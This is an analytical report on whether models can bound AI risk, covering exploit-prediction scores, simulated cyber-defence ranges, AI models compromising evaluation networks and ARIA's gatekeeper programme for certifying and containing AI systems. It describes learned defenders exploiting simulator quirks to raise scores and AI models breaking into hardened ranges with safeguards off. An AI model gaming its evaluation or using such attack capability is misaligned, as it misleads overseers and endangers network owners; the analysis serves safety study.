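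CVSS predicts attacks barely better than chance. It scored 0.051 on the ranking measure that Jacobs and colleagues used, and a random order would have scored about 0.04. CVSS wasn't designed to predict attacks, though, and a regulator still needs something like it because EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. *Ties at the Top* (2026) cites research in which different evaluators rated flaws inconsistently, so the severity ratings are uncertain too.

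### Independent tests

The developers produced most of these figures, and outsiders can't fully reproduce them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the model or its underlying data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, criticised the second version for its opaque process and its dependence on data that donors could stop providing.

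Anyone can test the published scores, however, and some results are much worse than the developers'. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) tested 28,377 flaws. At an EPSS threshold of 0.088, recall was 48.89 per cent, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026). The developers had found 82 per cent at the same threshold. The two tests used different sets of flaws, so both figures could be right, but a company can't assume that the higher one applies to its own software.

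One difficulty is deciding what counts as exploited. Outsiders often use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In December 2022 the sensors behind EPSS recorded attacks on almost 8,000 flaws, while the list had fewer than 900. The evidence of exploitation is stronger for flaws on the list, and EPSS seems to perform worse on them. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies that found EPSS scores were often low or missing when CISA added flaws to the list.

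Scoring systems also disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared four of them on 600 Microsoft flaws, and only five flaws appeared in every system's top 100. Four random lists of 100 would share about half a flaw on average, so the systems agree more than they would by chance, but too little to settle what to patch first. Only 13 of the 600 flaws were on CISA's list, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), which is too few to show which system was right.

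The fastest attacks are especially hard to predict. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that 42 per cent of the flaws exploited within a day had EPSS scores below 10 per cent. This is likely because EPSS relies heavily on published attack code and references to the flaw, and there may be little of either on the first day.

### What the scores leave out

EPSS counts any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, even a failed attack on a computer that doesn't have it. A score of 90 per cent therefore means that someone will very probably try to exploit the flaw somewhere, and a particular company's risk could be far lower. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws on one device. If a laptop has 30 flaws with a score of 1 per cent each, and attacks on them are independent, there is a 26 per cent chance that attackers will target at least one of those flaws, though possibly on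 someone else's laptop. To estimate the risk to one laptop, its owner would also need to know how often attackers reach it, which EPSS doesn't provide.

EPSS also covers only published flaws. An attacker may know of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't, or may get in without one, for example by using a leaked password, which EPSS doesn't score. In the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

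The sensors also miss some attacks on published flaws. They detect only attacks that somebody has programmed them to detect, and most of the sensors sit where a company's network meets the internet. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them less suitable for detecting attacks on medical devices and industrial control systems. The scores are therefore least reliable for insulin pumps and power stations, where a successful attack could do the most harm.

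Attackers can also read the scores, and low-scoring flaws become more useful to them if defenders leave those flaws unpatched. A published epidemic forecast can similarly change how people behave. As of 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that this had happened with EPSS. AI gives attackers another reason to use neglected flaws, because an automated attack can try every internet-facing system a company has. A person with limited time has to choose the most promising flaws, and EPSS depends partly on that choice being predictable.

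### Insurance loss models

Cyber-insurance models estimate financial losses rather than which flaws will be attacked. A simple model multiplies the expected number of claims by their average cost. If each of 1,000 customers has a 2 per cent chance of making a claim each year, and the average claim is £200,000, the insurer expects to pay £4 million a year. The insurer can be wrong about many individual customers as long as the errors cancel out, but a regulator who wants to limit the risk at one hospital needs an accurate estimate for that hospital.

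The errors don't cancel out if 300 of the customers use the same cloud provider, because one breach there could produce 300 claims instead of the expected 20. An insurer can cap what it pays for such an event, but the customers bear the rest of the loss. Insurers can check their models against past claims, but they generally keep the detailed data private, which makes it hard for others to validate the models.

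### The jump in October 2026

An attack rate estimated from past data is useful only if the rate stays fairly stable. Companies in Japan must report personal data breaches to the Personal Information Protection Commission. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), reports of unauthorised access stayed below 200 a month from April to June 2026, then reached 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September and 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year.

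There were 1,264 reports from April to September, or 6.9 a day. Someone who assumed this rate would continue and breaches were independent would have expected about 110 reports in those 16 days. They would have put the chance of more than about 145 at one in a thousand.

Suppose an AI system had asked to postpone a patch for a month, with the risk of a breach limited to one in 500, and a model fitted to the April–September data had estimated that risk at one in 1,000. The request would have passed with a safety factor of two. If the company's risk rose in proportion to the reports, the actual risk was about one in 130, nearly four times the limit. A safety factor of eight would have covered the error, but the earlier data gave little reason to choose one that large, because the monthly number of reports had only about tripled between the previous year's average and September.

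The breaches were also not independent. An attack on one cloud provider can lead to reports from many companies, so the 830 reports may reflect far fewer attacks. That makes the jump easier to explain, but each company's data still leaked. The figures cover only 16 days in one country, and the rate may fall again. Many of the breaches probably involved AI tools, though the reports don't show how many.

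A monitor that watched for a rise in attacks might have reacted late. In Britain, software makers were issuing patches at record rates by 22 September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still hadn't observed one on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. An approval based on the NCSC's assessments could have used the old attack rate for nearly three months after the rise began.

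### Defences that don't depend on the attack rate

The NCSC's officials also wrote in their report that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, explains that the attackers were using known weaknesses, most of which organisations could still patch. The attacks also create a lot of suspicious activity that defenders can detect, though Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's warning that future tools may be stealthier.

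If the NCSC is right, a company that follows this advice has much less reason to worry about the attack rate. But the agency can describe only the attacks it knows about, and those that get past good defences may also be the hardest to notice. Many companies also lack the capacity to follow the advice. A quarter of the companies in the patching survey fixed less than 6.6 per cent of their open flaws each month, and some security firms are now turning clients away (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Patching faster has its own risks, as the CrowdStrike update showed. Johnson mentions recent US outages that appear to result partly from widespread patching.

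A regulator can avoid estimating the attack rate by assuming that an attack is certain, which sets P(attack) to 1. The risk of a breach then can't exceed P(success | attack), however many attackers there are. A small chance of success per attempt can still add up to a large risk, because AI agents can easily try again. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. The company therefore needs either a proof that an attack can't succeed or a firm limit on the damage.

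For example, a company could assume that attackers already control its web server, and put a small program between that server and the database that releases at most 100 customer records an hour. Attackers using that route could then take at most 2,400 records on any day. The company would have to verify the program and show that no other route leads to the database, but existing tools can do much of that work. Some real customers would also have to wait when more than 100 log in within an hour.

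## Simulated networks for training and testing cyber defence

An automated defender can disconnect an infected computer within seconds, before anyone on the security team has read the alert, but it can also disconnect a healthy one. Suppose an AI system that protects a hospital's network proposes isolating the server that holds blood test results, because of an alert about a possible break-in. Isolating the server may stop an attack from spreading, but if the alert is wrong, doctors lose access to the results needlessly. To certify the action, a regulator would need a model that predicts what happens both when the alert is right and when it is wrong.

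Researchers have built many simulated networks, mostly to train AI systems that learn cyber defence by trial and error, since no hospital would let such a system make its early mistakes on a working network.

### Simulators, emulated networks and cyber ranges

An abstract simulator represents each computer as a record in memory instead of running real software. Simple rules determine what an attack or a defence does to each computer. A defender can practise millions of decisions this way, but the simulator leaves out anything its designers didn't write a rule for, such as a program that crashes when its database disappears.

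An emulated network runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, so actions have their real technical effects, including unexpected ones. It is much slower than a simulation, and emulated networks have usually been small. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) found that every earlier study that trained and tested learned defenders on emulated networks used fewer than ten computers.

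A cyber range is an emulated network set up for exercises, with monitoring tools, attackers and sometimes simulated staff who send emails and open files. It leaves out most of what accumulates in a real organisation's network, such as forgotten machines and undocumented connections between systems.

Designers of a simulated network decide what the defender can see, what it can do and how to score it, so even a perfect copy of a real network wouldn't be enough. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 25 specialists who complained of "magic" observations. For example, a simulator may show the defender that an attacker controls a computer, which no real monitoring tool can do reliably.

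### The CAGE challenges

The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the basis of the CAGE challenge contests. It also has an emulated mode for checking trained defenders, but that mode is closed source, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023).

In the early challenges, an attacker has broken into one computer on a small company network and tries to spread to the others. The defender can analyse a computer for signs of attack, remove a malicious program, or restore the whole machine from a clean copy. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that human defenders have more options than these.

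The first challenge used three scripted attackers. One headed straight for an important server, one explored the network, and one did nothing. Games lasted 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the defender lost 10 points for every step in which the attacker controlled the server. The winning defender lost an average of 8.09 points in the 100-step games against the direct attacker and 4.58 against the explorer, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

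*Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the winner's developers trained a separate policy against each of the two active attackers, then a third policy to choose between them. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) reports that hierarchical methods of this kind also did best in the second challenge. The approach is a sensible way to win the contest, but much of its skill lies in recognising which of two known programs is attacking.

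Average scores can't show whether the attacker ever took the server, though the winners concluded from theirs that, on average, it never did. Their average loss of about 8 points a game would also result if the attacker held the server for ten steps in 8 per cent of games and the defender lost nothing in the rest. A regulator would need to know how often the attacker took the server.

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has a larger network, a team of defenders and simulated users. The team loses points when users lose work or can't reach a service, so the score includes some disruption. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the two defenders that other researchers usually use as baselines. They kept the scripted attacker's list of actions but changed how often it used each one. For example, in some situations they raised from 50 to 80 per cent the chance that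 it would try to break into a computer it had scanned. The new attacker also returned more often to computers it already controlled.

| Defender | Average loss, standard attacker | Average loss, changed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 187 | 1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | 136 | 843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as much. If a regulator had based a limit on the standard attacker, a safety factor of five would not have covered this change in the attacker's habits, even though the attacker used no new techniques.

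### Learning the simulator's quirks

A defender that learns by trial and error will adopt anything that raises its score, including tricks that work only in the simulator. Suppose a simulated attacker always pauses for three steps before moving to another computer. The defender might learn to restore machines on a fixed timetable and ignore the alerts. It would score very well in the simulator but fail against an attacker that didn't pause. As with the optimizer's curse, the longer the defender searches, the more likely it is to find such a flaw in the simulator.

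Penalties can also train a defender to make bad decisions. If the penalty is 1 point for restoring a server and 10 points for leaving it in an attacker's hands for another step, restoring it lowers the expected penalty whenever the chance of a break-in is above 10 per cent. A defender that followed this rule could wipe a hospital server on a suspicion that was wrong almost nine times out of ten.

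CAGE 4's published rules say that a defender must wait for one action to finish before starting another. If it doesn't wait, the simulator silently discards the new order. But if the order was to restore a computer, the simulator still deducts a point, a penalty missing from the published table. The two leading defenders avoid this because their code checks whether an action is still running. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL Expert, it lost more than twice as many points, although the simulator carried out the same actions as before.

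Chance also affects the scores. Two identical copies of KEEP playing the same 100 games could differ by up to 14.9 points on average because the defender makes some of its choices at random. The top two entries on the contest's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

These faults can be repaired, and *CybORG++* (2024) provides a debugged version of the second challenge. But CAGE 4 was the standard comparison for new defenders before anyone measured how much the discarded orders hurt performance.

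### From a simulator to 37 machines

Several groups have moved attack programs from a simulator to something more realistic. In *NASimEmu* (2023), a program trained in simulation moved through an emulated network of ten machines. Real connections sometimes failed, but the program recovered by repeating the action. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), Saika, Du and Piplai moved attack programs between platforms without retraining them. In one case, the win rate fell from 60.5 per cent in the original simulator to 45.2 per cent after the move.

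An attacker can easily recover from a failed action by repeating it, but a defender that shuts down the wrong server has already caused harm. A UK defence research programme had some success in moving a trained defender to a realistic system, though Hicks and colleagues describe the engineering work as considerable.

Nyberg and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a defender. They trained it on two million steps in a simulator, then connected it to a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. An automated attacker had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

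At each 30-second step, the penalty rose for every machine that the attacker controlled and every machine that the defender had shut down or blocked. The researchers ran 134 of these two-hour trials, about 30 for each automated defender. They compared two trained defenders with a simple rule that reacted to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in analysing security logs. The table gives average penalties with simulated staff at work on the network. The narrow attack followed the fastest path to the payroll server, while the broad attack spread more widely.

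| Defender | Narrow attack: cost of defence | Narrow attack: total cost | Broad attack: cost of defence | Broad attack: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 8,046 | 9,525 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 11,770 | 13,205 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Trained with 1% alert errors | 4,157 | 5,812 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 815 | 2,956 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

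The better of the two trained defenders reduced the total harm from the broad attack by about a fifth. Against the narrow attack, it led to twice as much harm as doing nothing. Both trained defenders stopped much of the attacker's progress, but they shut down or blocked too many healthy machines. The human defenders did far better than any program against the broad attack, though only two of them faced it.

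False alerts caused much of the trouble. The better defender had trained in the simulator with a false alert rate of 1 per cent for each kind of attack step. On the real software, with staff at work, the rate was 3.3 per cent, or about eight false alerts in two hours for each kind of step. Training with the measured rate might well improve the result, so this part of the error is reducible. But the rate would be different on another network, and would change whenever staff started using a new program.

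A language model could skip some of this training, because it has already been trained on a good deal of security material and can interpret an alert in context. Hicks and colleagues also suggest using language models to play the attackers and the staff, which would make both less predictable than scripted versions. But a language-model defender needs realistic tests as much as any other defender, because general knowledge of computer security doesn't include which of a hospital's systems stop working when a particular server goes offline.

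### The cost of disconnecting a server

Under the Swedish scoring, the value of a defensive action depends heavily on the penalty for disruption. The defender lost 5 points per step for shutting down an office computer and 7 for leaving it under the attacker's control. Shutting it down was therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the attacker controlled it, or soon would, was above 71 per cent. Against the narrow attack, the better trained defender would have beaten doing nothing only if damage from the attack had counted about 3.4 times as much as it did. A bank might be more willing than a hospital to choose such a weighting.

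The scoring also added up penalties for each machine separately. Shutting down the name server, which other machines use to find each other, carried a penalty of 5 points per step, the same as shutting down an office computer. In a real organisation, losing the name server could stop work on many machines at once. Training on such a score does not teach a defender to be more careful with it.

Some side effects surprised the researchers. In the first version of the blocking action, a blocked machine could no longer send alerts to the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer monitor the machine that most needed watching. The simulated staff also switched computers back on after the defender had shut them down, as real staff probably would, until the researchers removed that ability.

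Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. Someone who can't break into the blood test server might set off alerts on it so that the defender takes it offline. This tactic would never appear in a simulator whose attacker only tries to take over machines.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses cyber ranges to measure how well AI models can attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI couldn't say whether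 the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, but AISI later reported that a newer version had completed both.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. It followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had compromised the range in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to withstand attack for much longer.

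The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and although automatic protection was running, no person or AI system was responding to the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach internal systems from the start, when they should first have had to break into the machines on the outside.

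So a range built by specialists and reviewed by a national security agency still differed from its design. The Swedish range did too. The researchers had meant to install monitoring software on the machine where the attack began, but it was missing throughout the evaluation and nobody noticed. In some earlier trials, a fault had left the attacker almost harmless, and the researchers credited the defenders. They discovered the fault only when they compared the defenders with doing nothing, which also scored very well. A regulator could reasonably require both that comparison and a trial run with no defender before each set of tests.

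The AISI results also show how quickly a test against one attacker goes out of date. Suppose a company had tested a network like Zero Energy against GPT-5.6 Sol 300 times and seen no successful attacks. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on that model's success rate would be 1 per cent. But those tests would not show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed. It succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which implies a success rate of at least 78 per cent there, with 95 per cent confidence. An approval based on such tests would have to lapse whenever a more capable model appeared, and attackers might have that model before the company could repeat the tests.

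### Could any of these tests bound the risk?

None of these environments is accurate enough to certify the isolation of the hospital's server. That inaccuracy is the main obstacle, whereas for blackouts and pandemics it is the number of trials. A large organisation could afford to run 3,000 trials here. A two-hour trial on the Swedish range takes about two and a half hours with preparation, so ten copies of the network could complete 3,000 in about a month. At the median cost of $168 a run, 3,000 attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $500,000.

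But all those trials would share the same attacker, the same simulated staff and the same list of costs. Validating them would require comparing the predictions with records of real break-ins in which an automated defender acted, and almost none exist. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by trial and error to respond to attacks on a working network. Simpler automatic responses are common, and their records would be a good starting point for validation.

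The hospital can learn more about what stops working when a server goes offline, because that mostly doesn't depend on the attacker. Staff could disconnect the blood test server during a planned drill, with paper records ready, and see which wards and machines have trouble. They would need to repeat the drill after major changes to the network.

For ordinary office computers, the hospital could let the defender act without a prediction from the simulator. A small, separate program could limit the defender to isolating two of these computers at a time, for up to 30 minutes unless a person extends this, and block it from isolating servers. A false alert, including one triggered by an attacker, could then take at most two office computers offline at once. Isolating two computers would not contain a fast attack that had already reached 20, so the hospital would still need someone on duty who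 could approve isolating more.

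## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the most direct attempt to use world models to certify AI systems. It is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was also lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

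### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after checking a proof about the effects of its actions. General-purpose AI models would do much of the work, in four steps:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the setting and a definition of harm. People audit every change.
2. A training process produces a neural network that does the task and is easy to prove things about.
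3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit under every starting condition that the world model allows.
4. A small, formally verified program checks the proof. If it is valid, the network can go into use.

The plan's example of a specification counts only harm that the AI system causes:

P(someone is harmed with the AI system, and would not have been if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

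An AI system can fail this specification even if it reduces the total number of blackouts. Suppose a grid would have 30 blackouts in 100,000 hours if the AI system did nothing. The system prevents 20 of them but causes 12 new ones, so the total falls to 22. It still fails, because 12 new blackouts in 100,000 hours is above the limit. The specification also depends heavily on the world model, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

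The plan needed practical demonstrations, and ARIA's 2024 call for applications, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams. A second phase would give about £8 million to between two and four of the best projects. Suggested uses included balancing electricity supply, optimising clinical trials, controlling medical devices and railway signals, and managing drug supply chains. ARIA hoped an operator in one of these fields would be using the system in practice by 2028.

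Applicants had to choose problems that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". The difficulty should come from many interacting parts, not from missing science, missing measurements or extreme sensitivity to starting conditions. Scheduling power stations fits this description fairly well. Epidemic interventions, also on ARIA's list, fit the description badly because researchers still dispute what individual measures achieved in 2020.

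ARIA left out verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. Two years later it became the programme's main application.

### SAGEflex and the edge of the grid

Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAGEflex, works on electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that Britain will have millions of these devices within a decade, too many for one central computer to schedule. SAGEflex therefore uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error alongside one another. Grid companies have been unwilling to adopt such methods because they lack safety guarantees.

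Checking each device separately isn't enough. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer rated at 400 kilowatts (kW), and together use 150 kW for everything except charging cars. Each home has a 7 kW charger. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight and every charger starts, demand jumps to 850 kW, although no charger has exceeded its own limit. The safety property has to cover total demand, for example by requiring it to stay below 400 kW on at least 9,999 nights in 10,000.

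Capping every charger at 2.5 kW would keep charging within the spare 250 kW, with no need to predict who plugs in. But when only ten cars are charging, they could all safely use the full 7 kW. A learned controller is worth having because it can use that unused capacity. Certifying it requires a model of the homes' other demand and of the local cables.

The SAGEflex team set out to produce test problems of increasing size, a platform for training and comparing controllers, and a version of that platform that works with the gatekeeper. It lists two main results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a method for coordinating large numbers of devices that accounts for network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of processors in an AI data centre so that it can help steady the grid's frequency after a disturbance.

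Both could be useful, but training a controller to respect a limit doesn't prove that it always will. PSAL Oxford reports neither a certified bound on risk nor a trial on a live network. The first phase required neither, since it asked teams only for hand-written models, test problems and a plausible route to practical use.

### Making medicines in a bioreactor

The University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca have a project on biopharmaceutical manufacturing, in which living cells produce a medicine. According to a job advertisement on Jobijoba, the work involves building mathematical models and algorithms to analyse these processes, with a focus on formal safety specifications. The university lists the project as active until 30 November 2027 and gives no results yet.

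Mirco Giacobbe, one of its two leaders, also has funding for a theory project on supermartingale certificates, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list. Such a certificate gives each state of a system a score that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm. The following invented example shows how one could work for a bioreactor.

Suppose a batch takes 48 hours, or 2,880 minutes, and spoils if it gets 2°C too warm. The model tracks temperature in steps of a quarter of a degree above the target, so the batch spoils at step 8. Each minute the temperature rises one step with probability 0.1. Otherwise the controller cools it by one step, or holds it at the target. Give step *x* the score

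V(*x*) = 9^(*x* − 8).

A spoiled batch has a score of 1, and no score is negative, so the average score at the end is at least as large as the probability of spoiling. If the score is now V and the batch is above the target, the average score a minute later is 0.1 × 9V + 0.9 × V/9, which equals V. At the target, it is 0.1 × 9V + 0.9V, or 1.8V, an increase of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. The score starts at 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, and its average rises by at most that increase each minute. After 2,880 minutes the average is below 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the probability of spoiling is at most about one in 19,000, which is within a limit of one in 10,000.

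Anyone can check this in a few lines, even if an AI system needed days to find the right score. Finding a score is much harder for a neural network that controls a complicated process, but checking it can stay comparatively simple.

Suppose the factory switches to a new cell line that gives off more heat, and the temperature rises with probability 0.2 each minute. The proof is still correct for the old model, but about 2 per cent of batches would spoil, 200 times the limit. A runtime monitor would help, because it would count about 60 rises in five hours when the old model predicts about 30. The chance of spoiling the batch within those five hours is about 0.2 per cent, so stopping then would remove most of the extra risk, but the remaining risk would still be 20 times the limit.

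Another project, run by the start-up HASH, studied drug supply chains. According to a public report from ARIA, the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals in 2025, then turned the processes they described into mathematical models. Interviews are a good way to learn what counts as harm, such as a vaccine staying warm for too long, but learning how often a refrigerated lorry breaks down requires maintenance records.

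None of these three projects has reported a guarantee tested outside simulation. ARIA cancelled the second phase, which was meant to turn the best of the early projects into working products.

### Why ARIA changed course

The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA moved the £18 million meant for the machine-learning part of the programme to the programme's software tools, just before applications closed. The money was to have gone to a single organisation that would adapt AI models to build world models, find proofs and train certifiable controllers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would arrive "by default", and that ARIA would probably not have selected any applicant.

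ARIA then dropped the planned second phase for physical systems and made cybersecurity the focus of its applications. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models and proofs | Theory, software and user interfaces | The same, with £18m more and a wider scope |
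| Machine learning | £18m for one organisation | Cancelled |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m for about ten teams | Existing projects continue to their planned end |
| Applications, second phase | About £8m for two to four teams in physical sectors | Cancelled, with £22m going to eight cybersecurity projects |

In *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan published in May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes: the speed of AI progress and the reduced likelihood of timely international agreement on using gatekeepers.

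The original plan relied on such an agreement because a gatekeeper restrains only the people who use it, and a company that skips the proofs can release its AI system sooner. Dalrymple used a simplified game-theory model to study when countries and companies would still agree to run powerful AI only inside certified systems. He thought they might if the arrangement could make advanced AI safe to release within 15 years and if, in the meantime, certified systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Because it had less hope of an agreement, ARIA decided to concentrate on making society harder to damage.

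A related reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, is that recent releases had disproved the programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper around a power station's own AI system does not stop an attacker who uses a different system.

The bet on AI progress has gone well so far for software, since Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries needed the kind of proof search that ARIA had intended to fund. Better AI may also write better models of grids and factories, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has taken, such as how an inverter behaves in a severe fault. The cancelled second phase might have produced some of those measurements.

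The changes are not evidence that modelling failed or that it succeeded. ARIA stopped the work on physical systems before any team could test its model in practice, and none of ARIA's stated reasons concerns the accuracy of those models. The programme was the best-funded chance to find out whether such models work, and it will now provide evidence mainly about computer systems.

### A verified firewall

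In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. The firewall would protect the link between two fixed points, such as a control room and a substation.

Engineers could build it by putting a small computer at each end and giving both the same secret key. The computer in the control room calculates a code from each command and the key, and attaches the code to the command. The computer at the substation recalculates the code and discards any message whose code doesn't match. It also discards any message whose serial number it has already seen, so that an attacker can't record a genuine "open the breaker" command and send it again later. A proof could show that the substation's program lets through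 only new commands from the control room, whatever messages arrive, on the usual assumption that nobody can forge the code without the key.

The firewall is far easier to certify than a switching plan because its certification needs no model of the attacker's habits and almost no model of the grid. But it also guarantees much less. If an AI system in the control room sends a properly signed command to open the wrong breaker, the firewall will deliver it. An attacker can still block the link, so the substation needs a safe way to operate without commands.

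Dalrymple gave two reasons for working on information technology. AI might change society soon, so results had to come sooner, and experiments on software give feedback much faster than experiments on physical systems. ARIA also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems as they carry out long research projects.

The aims of the eight cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, further teams will build components in eight-week cycles, state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover, and hand each component to a separate team that tries to break it. These attacks will test the assumptions as well as the code. The first-phase projects on physical systems have yet to report this kind of outside check.

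Each new team can receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The latest deadline was 31 October 2026, and in early December ARIA had not set the dates of the next round.

### From correctness to consistency

The May 2026 plan still includes work on physical systems once the tools improve. It treats engineered systems differently from scientific models. For energy, transport or medical devices, Ammann still wants certified control, with a proof that the main controller, runtime monitor and backup together meet a safety specification. In other cases, software would give people recommendations with guarantees that hold relative to a formal model.

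For epidemics, climate, ecosystems and economies, the plan's goal is to make scientific models more formal and easier to audit and combine, "not certified autonomy". Because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, this may mean "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", according to the plan.

Ammann doesn't define the two terms precisely. Presumably, a correctness proof would show that a policy keeps the risk of harm below a limit, while a consistency check would show only that a model's assumptions don't contradict one another or the available evidence.

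Consistency checks between models would be useful. The original plan described linking an epidemic model to a grid model, because a lockdown changes when and where people use electricity. If most offices are empty in the epidemic model but full in the grid model, a program could find the contradiction automatically. Teams of modellers easily miss such contradictions, especially when each team knows only its own part.

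With only a consistency check, the limit on risk is lost. The two epidemic models that gave identical forecasts while schools stayed shut would both pass, because each is free of contradictions and they fit the data equally well. But they predict different rates of spread if the schools reopen, and a government can't use the check to decide which model to believe or how probable either is.

A government could still use the check cautiously, by keeping every model that passes and choosing only policies that look acceptable in all of them. In this example, both models predict that cases would grow if schools reopened, so the government could keep schools closed without knowing which model is right. But all the models could be wrong if they left out the same thing, such as the virus spreading in care homes.
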